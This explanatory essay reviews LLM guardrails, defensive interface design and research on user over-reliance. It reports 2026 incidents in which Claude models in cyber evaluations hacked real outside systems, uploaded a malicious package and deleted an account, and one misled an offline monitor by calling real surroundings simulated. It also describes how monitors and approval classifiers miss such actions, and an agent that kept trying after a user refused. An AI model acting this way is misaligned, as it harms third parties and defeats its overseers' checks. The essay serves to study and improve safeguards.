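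Training affects how a model tends to behave wherever it runs. A guardrail filters only the inputs and outputs of one product. If another company builds on the same model without the guardrail, its customers have only the protection that training provides. A product team usually has little control over the training of a hosted model, but it can change a guardrail within hours. It can also switch the guardrail off, and then the model's own tendencies matter a great deal.

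### Agents and the 2026 incidents

Content checks assume that harm is visible in text, but an agent can also do harm through a series of commands that each look routine. Lenin and colleagues exclude actions and tool calls from their guard's scope unless they appear as text in the answer.

Four incidents at Anthropic, where Yan now works, show how much this matters. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and the fourth in September. All four happened during security exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards used for the released versions.

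According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but another configuration error prevented this, and the model then entered an outside system.

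Anthropic later tested whether its existing checks would have stopped the first three. Its cyber classifiers screen for hacking, the action check in Claude Code, its coding product, can block each action before it happens, and an offline monitor reviews records afterwards.

| Model | Cyber classifiers | Actions the action check would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | would have blocked it | 66% | would probably have missed it |
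| Claude Opus 4.7 | would have blocked it | 55% | would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | would have blocked it | 7% | would have flagged it |

The cyber classifiers look best, but they detect hacking as a subject, and the harm came from attacking machines whose owners had not agreed to take part. They would have reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. They would also have blocked a properly isolated exercise, so Anthropic does not use them in these tests.

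The internal research model's actions looked so much like a normal exercise that the action check would have let 93% of them through. The offline monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it. Mythos 5, however, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. This misled the monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

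The claim that no single text looks wrong fits the internal research model well but the other two less well, since the action check would have denied more than half of those two models' actions. When Anthropic replayed key moments, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, but in none that included an added note saying access was prohibited.

### Rare failures and layers of defence

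Yan's advice to read and label samples works for failures that are common enough to appear in a sample. If a team reads 400 outputs without finding a given failure, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.75%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million outputs without that failure. This limit matters more for a company whose agent can delete customer records, where even one serious mistake may be intolerable, than for a shop that can tolerate an occasional rude reply.

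Anthropic's searches show how hard rare failures are to find. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. The company later scanned about 481 million, including records from training and testing. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

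A team can also recreate the conditions for a rare failure instead of waiting for it. In 150 simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often it would happen in normal use. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included such a situation and had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

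Anthropic's response resembles what Yan recommends for products. The company read the records, identified specific failures, built evals for them and measured whether newer models did better. The practitioner's approach is strong here because it deals with failures that a team can observe, count and start fixing now. The causes of misaligned behaviour are harder to establish. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence, although newer models do this less.

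Practitioners and safety researchers also agree on using several layers of defence. If two checks each independently miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same requests, the second check adds nothing. Anthropic found that its probe and its classifier tend to catch different things, so combining them helps. The offline monitor was much less independent, because it relied on Mythos 5's own account of the situation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended, a safeguard that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

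## Interface design that expects the model to be wrong

Defensive UX deals with errors that get past the guardrails. Yan says it aims to guide users' behaviour, prevent misuse and handle errors gracefully. At the online shop, buttons for common questions would guide customers towards what the assistant does well. A notice that it can't authorise refunds would discourage them from relying on it for that, and a link to a human agent would help when an answer is wrong.

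### Three sets of guidelines

Yan notes that he is not a designer. He takes his patterns from guidelines that Microsoft, Google and Apple first published in 2019, before LLM chatbots were common.

Microsoft documented its method in the most detail. For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues collected 168 candidate guidelines from industry, the press and academic papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped any that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI. That left 20, which they cut to 18 after trying them on 13 products and features. Each is a short instruction, such as "Support efficient dismissal", that applies at first use, during use, when the system is wrong, or over the long term.

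The researchers then asked 49 practitioners to look for each guideline in 20 popular products, including email, navigation and shopping services. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Products commonly failed to tell users how often the system might be wrong or why it had done something. The study tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, not whether people make fewer mistakes with products that follow them.

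Google's *People + AI Guidebook* draws on academic research and the experience of more than a hundred employees. Yan describes 23 patterns in it, which Google groups by questions developers face, such as how to introduce users to a new feature. Apple's guidelines draw on its own design experience and cite little research. They start with the role of machine learning in an app, such as whether a feature depends on it, as Face ID does, or could work without it, as the iPhone keyboard could.

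Yan attributes the differences to company culture. He thinks Google writes more about training data and model development because engineers drive the company, and that Microsoft's academic approach explains its interest in mental models (users' ideas of how a system works). Apple concentrates on a seamless experience. Wright, Wang and colleagues had already offered much the same explanation, with counts, in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020). Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned mental models, though that is only about seven of 18.

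### Yan's four patterns

All three companies advise developers to set the right expectations. Yan's example is Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, which displayed a short disclaimer with its results. In his screenshot, the disclaimer accompanies code that does not run. It gives users a reason to test the code but doesn't show which line is wrong. Yan accepts that disclaimers may reduce trust at first, but he expects them to build it later because fewer users will overestimate the product and be disappointed. A more specific notice may help more, and the *mental models* chapter of Google's guidebook recommends explaining what a product can and cannot do.

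Efficient dismissal lets users easily ignore a bad suggestion. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, displays suggested code at the cursor, and a programmer who doesn't want it keeps typing. The drawback for the company is that people may use the feature less, but Yan considers lower use better than annoying them.

Attribution shows users where an answer came from. Microsoft's Bing Chat cited web pages so that users could judge the sources. Yan suggests that a shop could put a quotation from a real review beside an LLM's explanation of why a customer might like a product. Apple describes a different kind of attribution, such as "Because you've read mysteries", which explains why a suggestion appeared but doesn't help the user check a fact. Apple also warns that a bare figure such as "97% match" doesn't give people enough information to make a choice. One drawback of attribution, which Yan doesn't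 mention, is that a citation may reassure people who never open it.

Anchoring on familiarity means building a new feature from controls people already know, so they can concentrate on their task. A shop might present an LLM's recommendations as an ordinary row of products. This design is less flexible, since shoppers cannot make an unusual request through a row of products.

### The argument about chat

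In July 2023 companies were adding chat to documents, databases and grocery shopping, but Yan doubted that it suited most products. Typing a request takes more effort than clicking on a picture, and he argued that effort raises expectations. He cited Netflix's report that users expect more from recommendations when they have actively searched. A mediocre suggestion would therefore disappoint more in a chat than in a row of pictures. An empty text box also doesn't show users what they can adjust, whereas a price slider does. He concluded that chat should be a secondary or tertiary option.

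Chat products have since become very popular. In a 2024 survey reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 85% of the US participants said they had used generative AI such as ChatGPT. Yan himself credited the interface with much of ChatGPT's success in his October 2023 talk, but he was comparing a chat window with having to call the model from code.

ChatGPT's popularity is weak evidence that chat would suit an online shop. People bring ChatGPT requests that nobody could have listed in a menu, whereas a shop knows roughly what its customers want and can offer pictures and filters. Yan's point about familiarity is weaker now that hundreds of millions of people know how to use a chat window. His point about effort still holds for simple tasks, and a shop could test it by comparing how quickly customers find a product by typing and by clicking.

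### Suggestions that users can correct

In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) compare three designs for a marketplace where every product needs a category. In one, the seller picks the category and an LLM later corrects mistakes. In another, the LLM picks it without involving the seller. In the third, the LLM suggests a category during the upload, and the seller can accept or change it.

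They prefer to have the LLM suggest a category that the seller can edit. Sellers would otherwise have to learn the marketplace's categories to choose one themselves, or leave the choice to the LLM and have no control over the result. If the LLM files a pair of headphones under hearing aids on its own, the listing may stay there until somebody complains. If it only suggests that category, the seller can correct it before the listing appears. The correction also gives the team a negative label for "hearing aids" and a positive one for "headphones".

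This works only if sellers read the suggestions. If a seller uploads 200 products in an afternoon and accepts every suggestion, including 10 wrong ones, all 10 errors go live, just as they would without the seller's review, and the software records them as correct. A model trained on these labels will learn its own mistakes. The team can estimate how often this happens by having staff check a random sample of accepted suggestions.

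Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, is scarce. When Yan asked an audience of about 500 people whether they often used ChatGPT's feedback buttons, about a dozen raised their hands. Implicit feedback comes from ordinary use, so there is far more of it. Copilot users accept a suggestion, accept and edit it, or ignore it. Midjourney users enlarge an image they like, ask for variations on a promising one, or run the prompt again if they like none.

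But these actions are easy to misread. Yan's example is a chatbot's button for copying code, which 30 to 50 people in the audience said they often used. The code in his example passes `nrows` to a file-reading function that does not accept that argument. A user would copy the code before discovering the error, so a team that counts copying as approval would add broken code to its training data. An ignored suggestion is also ambiguous, because the programmer may not have looked at it. Later actions are more informative, such as whether people keep the code after running it.

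### Do disclaimers and citations prevent over-reliance?

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with an LLM's response. They varied whether the response was correct and whether it included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

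| Response | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to agree with both. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between the two rows with explanations. In those rows, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points, but more than three-quarters of participants' answers still agreed with the model's error. Participants clicked on a source in only 22 to 28%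 of cases.

The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages. Li and Aral compared valid links with broken or invented ones in an experiment with 4,927 US adults who rated answers from Google's AI search. Both kinds of link raised trust by about the same amount. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that random citations raised trust. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, although suspicious people may be more likely to check. Both studies measured trust rather than the correctness of decisions, but they suggest that a product should verify its links before displaying them.

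The evidence for disclaimers is mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered questions from a US law-school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a permanent disclaimer telling them to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. All three reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the law-school questions. Each participant answered just four questions, so the experiment cannot show whether people stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day, or whether disclaimers build trust in the long run, as Yan predicts. A smaller survey, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), found no significant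 effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bolder.

Displaying the model's uncertainty can backfire. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting reduced trust even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones, and people spent less time examining the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in a large experiment that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot errors. Marking it for each relationship stated in the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

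Working links to good sources have the best support of these methods, though their effect is modest. A team that adds a disclaimer or confidence colours should test whether its own users make better decisions, because lower trust may only mean that they now ignore correct answers too.

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent's error can do harm before anyone sees it. The usual protection is a permission prompt, which shows the user the next action and waits for approval. Like an editable suggestion, this depends on people reading what they approve.

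Users often fail to reject dangerous commands when asked for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But the company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who are.

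Fatigue is one likely cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Many users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking.

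In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. A prompt might show `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A preview of the effects, such as "this will delete 340 files", would be easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that goes further by linking each request to the agent's earlier actions and showing their combined consequences. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections may be about taste, not safety.

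Letting users undo an agent's actions reduces the need for confirmation prompts. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because version control records the changes and a developer can review them later. But nobody can reliably take back a password the agent has published. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore suggests that prompts should state whether the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation if not. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, and the agent kept trying other ways.

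Developers have begun to replace some permission prompts with classifiers. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic review mode, and Anthropic made its own version the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, explains the design. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Both are given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot get an action approved. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

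In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. Data from real sessions are consistent with this. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

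The classifier does less well when an agent goes too far in trying to help. In the March tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

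Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for people who read every approval prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That review is more likely to work if the user hasn't just approved 50 routine commands, which is a good reason to save approval prompts for actions that can't be undone.
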